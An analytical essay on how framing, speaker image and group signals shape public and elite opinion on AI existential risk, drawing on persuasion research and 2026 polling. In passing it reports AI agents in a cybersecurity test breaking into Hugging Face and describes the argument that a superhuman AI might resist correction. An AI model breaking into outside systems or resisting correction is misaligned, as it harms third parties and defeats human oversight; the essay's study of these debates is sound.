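# How framing, image and argument shape the debate about AI risk

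## The debate, its camps and the ways a message can persuade

The debate about AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, a possibility that writers in the field call existential risk from AI. For years philosophers and computer scientists argued about it in small circles. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, company executives, legislators, investors, television hosts and much of the public have joined in, and most of them cannot check the technical claims. They judge partly by the arguments, but they also respond to the words used to describe the danger, the speaker's character and apparent motives, and the side the speaker seems to be on. How much each influence matters is an empirical question that psychologists were studying long before the public debate about AI.

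The claim is roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that match and then exceed people at most intellectual work. They train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and nobody, including the builders, can reliably predict or control the result. This is the central complaint of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). A system more capable than its makers, with aims at odds with theirs, might resist correction, and people might not get a second try. Any firm or country that slows down falls behind its competitors. Those who argue this in public, here called safety advocates, disagree about dates and probabilities. Some say the date matters less than their critics suppose. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to a set of interviews from late 2025, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says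 the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that even a thirty-year horizon would justify putting a lot of people to work on the problem.

Sceptics have several replies, not all of them compatible. Some doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people in every domain, is near or even a coherent idea. Others expect powerful AI but think its effects will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, or that engineers will fix faults as they appear. Some argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Others point to the track record of predictions about AI. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is a label, usually hostile, for people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity).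 The strength of this last argument depends on how the most recent model performed.

### The camps

The best-known safety advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize. Another is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that discusses human extinction by the mid-2030s. Many early advocates came from two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who gathered online around the study of good reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes effective altruists as funders and "safetyists" as researchers and campaigners. That distinction is hard to maintain, since the guide puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of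 the most insistent campaigners, among the effective altruists.

The AI ethics camp gives priority to present harms such as biased hiring and facial recognition systems, surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and environmental damage from data centres. Its most prominent voice is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor speak for those who see AI as a normal technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks, as the main defence against catastrophe. It also warns that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could make matters much worse. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says transformative effects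 will arrive "over decades". The pair have since had to explain on their site, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they did not choose "normal" to make light of the adjustment ahead. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few restrictions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is their main pamphleteer. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* quotes a manifesto in which he accuses those who fear the pace of AI of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering. The "tech right", represented by Sacks, wants the same things and gives American dominance over China as a further reason. According to Texas Public Radio, Andreessen, his business partner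 Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and runs campaigns against advocates of regulation.

The populist right belongs to the same political coalition as the tech right but wants nearly the opposite. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, objects to job losses, the power of technology companies and what AI may do to children and religious life. In September 2026 he appeared at a Washington conference with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions on AI. They agreed on little else. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.

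News coverage tends to reduce the debate to believers against doubters, which hides most of what the parties disagree about. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, examines the 2023 Munk Debate, a staged public contest on whether AI poses an existential threat. Two researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, argued that it does. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who thinks AI will bring great benefits and that its faults are technical problems with solutions, and Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that AI will soon be capable enough to threaten humanity and worries about jobs and disinformation. LeCun and Mitchell argued for the same side, but their arguments were in tension with each other. The alliances also depend on the question being debated. Safety advocates side with the ethics camp against accelerationists on whether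 governments regulate too little, but they side with accelerationists on whether human-level AI could come within five years.

Even three sides are too few to describe the debate. A reader commenting under the essay points out that Bengio worries about both extinction and corporate power, and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warn of the danger while building the technology. The commenter thinks this last position baffles the public most. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* adds business revenue and national security as separate motives, which people who disagree about risk can share.

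### From a 2014 book to the autumn of 2026

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case for taking AI risk seriously at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), but for most of a decade the subject was left to specialists. The pause letter of 22 March 2023 brought it to a wider public. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter, which gathered 31,810 signatures, combined worries from several camps (propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace us) and proposed a long list of policies, from independent audits to liability for harm.

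Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies selling AI did not sign the open letter calling for a pause on AI development. Some early signatures, including one in the name of the Chinese president, were fake, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Gebru and three co-authors, whose paper the letter cited, complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, made the more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

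Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, took the opposite approach. On 30 May 2023 it released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a short preamble, which explained that the statement was brief because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, was more open about the strategic aim, which was to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinions.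 Because the statement asked for no particular policy, people who disagreed about policy could sign it.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its site lists 134,015 signatories. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller that September. A year later, a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, along with disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems, brought the largest surge of attention so far.

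### Reasons, frame, image and group signal

The one-sentence extinction statement is a useful example of what a message carries besides its argument, because it contains no argument and gives no account of how AI might kill anyone. A reason makes a conclusion more likely if the reason is true, and a listener can in principle assess it without knowing who offered it. The pause letter, by contrast, did contain reasons: that the systems are becoming competitive with people, that nobody can control them reliably, and that the laboratories are racing.

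The sentence does have a frame, a choice of which aspect of an issue to stress. Pandemics and nuclear war bring to mind governments, treaties and emergency powers. If the sentence had listed AI alongside electricity or the internet, readers would have approached the same facts with different associations. Frames about AI differ in more than whether they stress danger or benefit. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. It found contests over whether people design AI or it emerges from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. The second contest matters a good deal for existential risk, because a takeover sounds absurd to someone who thinks of AI as a tool, even before they hear the argument.

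The statement also drew on image, meaning what an audience believes about a speaker's character, competence and normality. The press release emphasizes prizes, textbooks and citation counts for this reason. "Vibes", the informal word for the overall impression a cause gives, mostly refers to image but includes some framing.

The last way a message can persuade is by signalling group membership. The list of names showed onlookers who belonged to the group, and that Meta did not. Vocabulary can also signal membership. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" once meant such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. By the time Axios published *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone claimed to favour it and its meaning depended on the speaker. A purer case is a Defense Department post of September 2026, quoted by Texas Public Radio: "Americanism,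 not effective altruism." The post shows clearly which side a patriot should take without making any claim about what AI will do.

### When arguments count and when cues do

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, is the usual account of when reasons outweigh other influences. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message's content. People who are both motivated and able to do this weigh the arguments, which the model calls the central route. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or charm, which it calls the peripheral route. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most persuasion involves some of each.

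*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) is the classic test. The experimenters told 145 University of Missouri undergraduates that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted recordings rated for broadcast quality. Each student heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The experimenters varied three things independently. Half the students believed the change might come the next year, when it could affect them, and the other half believed it would come in ten years. Half believed the text came from a commission under a Princeton professor, and half believed it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard eight strong arguments, with statistics such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had adopted the exam. The other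 half heard eight weak arguments of equal total length, including that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

The table gives average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher scores are more favourable. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| When the exam would start, and source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
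|---|---|---|
| Next year, commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

On average, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 points when the exam was close and by about 0.3 when it was distant. The commission's name showed the opposite pattern, adding about 0.1 when the exam was close and 0.7 when it was distant. Strong arguments also improved the speaker's image more than the commission's name did. They raised the students' rating of the speaker's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while the name raised it from 5.7 to 6.8.

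The experiment was small, with about 18 students in each cell, and the interaction between involvement and expertise was only just statistically significant. Indifferent students may also have given the arguments some weight. In the bottom row, the strong version still did half a point better, although with cells this small the gap could be due to chance. Other studies found a similar pattern, though. In Chaiken (1980), involved listeners responded to the number of arguments and uninvolved ones to the speaker's likability. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, found the pattern again with magazine advertisements and sports celebrities. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported the model's main prediction. The article adds that the model also predicts more durable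 attitudes from the central route.

Petty and colleagues changed how much students cared about exams by changing the date the exams would take effect. Warnings about AI also come with dates. On this model, a person who thinks the danger is decades away has little motive to work through a technical argument and will go by the speaker instead. This extrapolates from exams to human extinction, but it is a reasonable starting point.

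The "unimodel" that Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose in *Persuasion by a Single Route* is a serious challenge to the two-route model. They argue that cues and arguments work by the same process. Suppose Dr. Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener reasons that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and that freon does. Another reasons that experts are usually right and that Dr. Smith is an expert. Both draw a conclusion from a general premise and a particular fact, so in their view the expert's standing is evidence, just as the chemistry is. They also argue that experiments fail to separate the kind of evidence from how long or difficult it is to process. Defenders of two routes have replied, for instance in *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, that the distinction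 still explains when and how attitudes change better than a single process does.

Whichever side is right about the psychology, Kruglanski and Thompson's point about evidence holds for AI risk. Relying on cues can be sensible, but some cues are far better evidence than others. A voter who cannot follow a machine learning paper learns something relevant when she hears that Hinton, who helped found the field, is alarmed. She learns less if equally qualified people disagree with him, as LeCun does, and almost nothing from seeing that an advocate dresses badly.

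### Public and elite audiences

A voter may give AI a few minutes a month, and nothing much happens to her if she gets it wrong. A senator has staff, briefings and access to the people who build the systems, along with donors, party leaders and an election to think about. Yet research on foreign policy gives little support for the idea that elites follow arguments while the public follows cues. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, by Guntermann and Lenz, reports that Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and found significantly different effects in only 19 of 162 comparisons. The experiments may have missed some real differences, but Kertzer's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to elites' demographic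 makeup rather than their knowledge.

Elites also react to what they believe the public thinks, and those beliefs can be wrong. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, matched surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 Americans, taken between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. The study did not cover AI, but a legislator who misjudges what voters think about trade or troops could as easily misjudge what they think about superintelligence, and would then resist or yield to pressure that does not exist.

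## Public concern, attention and the sense that opinion is shifting

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. A quarter of them thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among the two issues that mattered most to them (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In total, 27% called extinction likely and 6% put AI in their top two. Only about 2% therefore did both, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have been concerned about something else, perhaps jobs.

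How worried people say they are about AI risk is separate from how much the issue matters to them (its salience). Both differ from perceived opinion, which is what people believe everyone else thinks. Pollsters seldom ask about perceived opinion, although it affects whether worried people speak up. Commentators who said in autumn 2026 that opinion was shifting could have meant any of the three, and the evidence for each is different.

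### How worried people are

Several national polls appeared in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the London firm Public First for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the network's own poll. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarises one by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was the last to appear that month. In the table, words in quotation marks come from the pollsters or the published reports.

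| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | As above | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
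| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Pace of development | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped completely |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Pace of development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September, adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
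| Quinnipiac University Poll | As above | What US AI companies should do (four options) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Two much-repeated numbers from that autumn are harder to trace. The betting site Polymarket announced, without naming the pollster, that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI. The source is probably Quinnipiac, whose 47% and 30% add up to 77%. The other number comes from David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a post in which Shor says that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". The post as quoted has no sample size or dates, but the figure is close to the 63% total of Public First's three answers.

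Much of the spread in these results comes from wording. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about what future AI "could potentially" do, and 73% said they were. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in fifty could honestly say the same. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, a much stronger claim, and only 27% agreed. The two polls were taken before and after an eventful summer, so a real change in opinion may explain some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because even in mid-September only 37% of Public First's respondents chose an answer stronger than "moderate".

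Answers to questions about a pause show the same sensitivity. Public First asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop while 47% wanted to slow down. The samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that many people who choose a pause over full speed would prefer a slowdown if offered one. Campaigners for and against a pause can therefore both cite accurate figures, either that about half of Americans want a pause or that seven in ten did not choose to stop.

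Support is even higher when campaigners ask people whether they back a single proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants a ban on superintelligence, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence outright. According to Common Dreams, more than two-thirds agreed with it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which argues for regulation, reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though people would have little reason to oppose an off switch if it had no drawbacks.

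Poll questions are more informative when they mention a drawback of caution, and most respondents still favour caution when they do. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Democrats tend to be more worried than Republicans, but Public First found that majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

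This concern doesn't necessarily mean that the public agrees with safety advocates about how the danger would arise. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments.

Russian respondents gave a comparable answer to a question that did specify loss of control. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a survey of 1,800 adults by Russian Field on 3–6 November. The survey asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were more justified or more exaggerated. The newspaper writes that over 60% called them justified, though its breakdown adds up to 59%. Another 31% called them exaggerated. Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified (68% of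 those over 60, compared with 49% of those under 30).

### How much it matters to them

Asking people whether AI worries them prompts them to think about it, so measuring its salience requires comparing it with other issues. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) does this with a "maxdiff" experiment, in which respondents see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, and their choices are combined into a ranking. The question was "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" In March 2026 AI ranked 30th of 40 issues, although it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked.

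In a post from the autumn quoted in thezvi, Shor wrote that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. When asked where AI now ranked, he said 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. That is roughly eight places higher than before. Mowshowitz, who is himself alarmed about AI, says its salience is still low and doubts that these polls would show as much hostility to AI if they were adjusted for that.

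ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argues in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the whole of another Blue Rose Research deck from the same month, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), is party messaging. It points to the last slide, which identifies the AI rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be careful with claims such as the one that 79% worry that the government has no plan for displaced industries. It is a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, because a firm that wanted to inflate the importance of AI would be unlikely to rank it 30th.

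Low salience also limits how much we can infer from the worry people report. People who rarely think about a subject have seldom tested their opinion of it, so their answers are more likely to depend on the wording of the question or the last thing they heard. But the "don't care" in Jain's title may be too harsh. A voter could think extinction likely and still rank it low because no candidate offers a remedy, or because paying this month's rent is more urgent.

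### How silence can break

Public opinion sometimes seems to change within weeks, and social scientists have several explanations that don't require many people to change their minds. One starts from pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most of the others don't. For example, when nobody follows a lecture, each student sees no hands raised, concludes that the others have understood, and keeps her own hand down, which misleads the rest.

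In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. He argues that people weigh the discomfort of hiding their opinion against the penalty for voicing it, and that the penalty shrinks as more people speak. He used the idea to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the dissidents. While people hide their opinions, nobody can see how close a society is to sudden change. A "preference cascade" is the chain reaction that follows when some people start to speak and lower the penalty for others.

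The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), how delicate such a chain can be. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already have spoken before she will. In a group of a hundred people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. Then the person with threshold 1 speaks, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have spoken.

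If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows, because the next two people each need two others to speak before them. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect, yet one person now speaks instead of everyone.

Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or less. If x people are speaking now, F(x) will speak in the next round, and the process stops when F(x) = x. In the original crowd F(x) is always x + 1, so one more person is ready to join each round. In the altered crowd F(1) = 1, so the process stops with one person speaking.

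The stalled crowd can restart if the person with threshold 50 decides, for her own reasons, to speak whatever the others do. Two people are then speaking, which is enough for the two whose threshold is 2. Those four speakers bring in the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and so on until all hundred are speaking. Nobody has changed their mind, though an observer would say that her statement persuaded everybody.

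The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else and that nobody falls silent again. People mostly watch their colleagues and friends, so a cascade can spread through one company or profession and stop there. Polls also don't reveal people's thresholds, so it is easy to explain any sudden change as a cascade afterwards but very hard to predict one.

### The events of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part.

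On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In a post quoted by Prospect, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years above 10%. The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported slowing down.

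Politicians reacted within weeks. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In an Intelligencer interview quoted in thezvi, he describes a Washington meeting with one representative where others kept walking in, about six in all, with questions such as "How much time do we have?" On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. A sympathetic commentator who watched all of it reported that every senator there already knew plenty about the Hugging Face incident, and that one asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. President Trump, who had dismissed the warnings, hosted a signing at which AI companies promised to police themselves.

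The writer Robert Wright told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he thought the administration was "feeling the heat" and doubted that either step would achieve much. Wright attributed that pressure mainly to OpenAI's agents, while Shapira named Coxon.

### Cascade, conversion or attention

Mowshowitz, who titled his account of that week "The Preference Cascade Continues", thinks the Hugging Face incident sped up the cascade and Coxon's resignation pushed it past a tipping point. If he is right, private opinion should have stayed fairly steady while public speech surged, and people should have revised their estimates of what others think. There are two main alternatives. Events may have changed minds, in which case private opinion should have moved over the summer. Or news coverage may have drawn attention to an existing worry, in which case salience should have jumped and might fall again.

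The best evidence on private opinion is a question Quinnipiac asked before and after the summer. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%. On this measure, opinion had shifted before the agents got into Hugging Face and before most people had heard of Coxon.

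Other surveys conducted before September also show that opinion of AI had already worsened. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans became less favourable towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, with the sharpest change among young adults. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* covers Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which 1,221 adults answered in April. AI entered the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh. Government corruption ranked first.

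None of this rules out that people have changed their minds on the narrower question of extinction. A person can come to fear an AI takeover without changing her view of how chatbots affect her daily life. Asking similar samples the same question about survival in June and October would be a much better test.

Still, the Fox and Future of Life Institute polls of late 2025 make a cascade among the general public look unlikely. Americans had been telling pollsters for most of a year that they wanted AI developed carefully, and there is little sign that they were hiding this view. Most were not discussing it much, which reflects low attention, and Shor measured a jump in attention.

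Preference falsification is more plausible inside the companies, where speaking out is riskier. According to thezvi, Palisade Research's published interviews with AI lab employees about existential risk came mainly from former staff, because current staff face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission to talk. The same newsletter reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where he had worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Employees at the labs also signed a joint letter about pacing frontier AI development. This roughly fits the threshold model, in which one person acts at the greatest personal risk and others follow at lower risk. But people who see the same rapid progress that O'Callahan cited can also reach his conclusion independently.

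The lawmakers are a mixed case. Greg Casar had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and been persuaded by it before the crisis, so he fits the picture of a sympathiser waiting for others to join him. The members who crowded into Soares's meeting fit it less well. They asked basic questions, which people who have long hidden a conviction do not usually do, and Soares had the impression that they were asking them for the first time. They seem to have been learning, perhaps because they had noticed that voters were paying attention. Legislators may also have underestimated how worried the public already was, as foreign policy elites misjudged how isolationist it was. That would be a sort of pluralistic ignorance, but showing it would take a survey of what legislators believed before September.

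Coverage can also feed what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repeated mention of a danger makes it easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely and people mention it more (*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, 1999). Prospect suggests something similar about September 2026. The article says that Coxon and Hubinger added nothing new, since Bostrom had made the case in 2014, and complains that journalists hardly questioned it because it came from people who build AI. It also allows that the posts may have been the final straw after long unease about what AI was doing to people's lives. From outside, an availability cascade looks like a preference cascade, in which people finally say what they already believed rather than adopting a belief because others voice it.

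The people who announce a cascade have a stake in it. If people decide whether to speak partly by what they think others believe, then announcing a cascade may help to cause one, which Mowshowitz and Soares would both like. Sceptics who describe the episode as a passing panic have the opposite incentive. Among the general public, more attention to an older worry best explains the polls. A cascade among AI researchers is a reasonable guess.

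### The November election

The public was still worried about AI at the time of the midterm elections on 3 November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, similar to what Quinnipiac found in March and September.

However, AI did not decide many votes. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of AI, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for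 Congress. It also cites Gallup, which ranked AI and data centres 10th of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change.

The same article reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The difference again comes from the question asked. Voters can name many major factors but only one most important issue, so an issue that half of them call major may still decide almost no votes.

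These results suggest that the September surge had not made AI a leading election issue by November. But we can't tell from them whether attention had faded since Shor's post, because he had ranked 39 issues facing the country, while Gallup ranked 11 and the Times asked for the single issue that would decide a vote.

Most of these questions also asked about AI and data centres together. Data centres were the closest thing to AI on the ballot, and most local measures to restrict them passed, including 21 in Ohio. Earlier CBS polling had found that opposition to data centres came from worries about the environment and local resources, so a voter who named AI and data centres as a major factor may have been thinking about her county's water supply.

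## How the description of the danger changes the response

Pollsters who asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development and continuing at full speed got different results from pollsters who also offered a slowdown. Campaigners, journalists and company executives make similar choices whenever they describe AI, but they seldom learn how people would have reacted to a different description. Experimenters can find out by showing different descriptions to different people.

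### Two kinds of frame

Equivalency frames put logically identical content in different words. The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another that had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it, although the outcome was the same.

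Emphasis frames stress different aspects of an issue. *Framing Theory* quotes a definition by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in which these frames offer "qualitatively different yet potentially relevant considerations". Most frames in the AI debate are of this kind. A headline about lost jobs and a headline about extinction describe different dangers, so a reader can react to them differently without being inconsistent, unlike someone who switches programmes because of the wording.

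To measure a frame's effect, an experimenter randomly assigns people to read one version of a text, another version or nothing, and then asks everyone the same questions. Suppose that people who read about extinction average 3.3 on a five-point scale of worry, and a control group that read nothing averages 3.0. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.3 points. Because the assignment was random, the groups differ only by chance in other respects, such as how worried they were beforehand. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. If the standard deviation here were 1.2, the effect would be 0.25 standard deviations.

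Most framing experiments show people only one frame, but in politics somebody usually replies. Chong and Druckman studied what happens when people hear competing frames. In a dispute over whether to allow an extremist rally, free speech is a strong frame for allowing it and public safety is a strong frame for banning it. When people hear both at once, the two tend to cancel out. A weak frame, such as the complaint that the rally will hold up traffic, does much less to offset a strong one.

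In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman presented competing messages at different times. The effect of the first message had often faded by the time people heard the second, so most people leaned towards whichever they had heard last. People who had formed a considered opinion on first hearing were more likely to keep it. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, how long an effect lasted also seemed to depend on how prominent the issue already was and which frames people had encountered. Chong and Druckman concluded that campaigners should communicate early, often and late. Most of the effect of American election advertising on voters also disappears quickly, although some of it lasted at least six weeks in the 2000 presidential race.

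AI is a fairly new issue that most voters rank low, so a single description of the danger should move opinion easily. The change may not last, though.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial expresses what researchers call the distraction hypothesis, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias and disinformation. This is the ethics camp's main complaint about safety advocates. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs extreme risks, quotes the editorial's line and disagrees with it.

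*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the complaint into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. Both need evidence. Investment in AI did rise as the warnings spread, for instance, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm.

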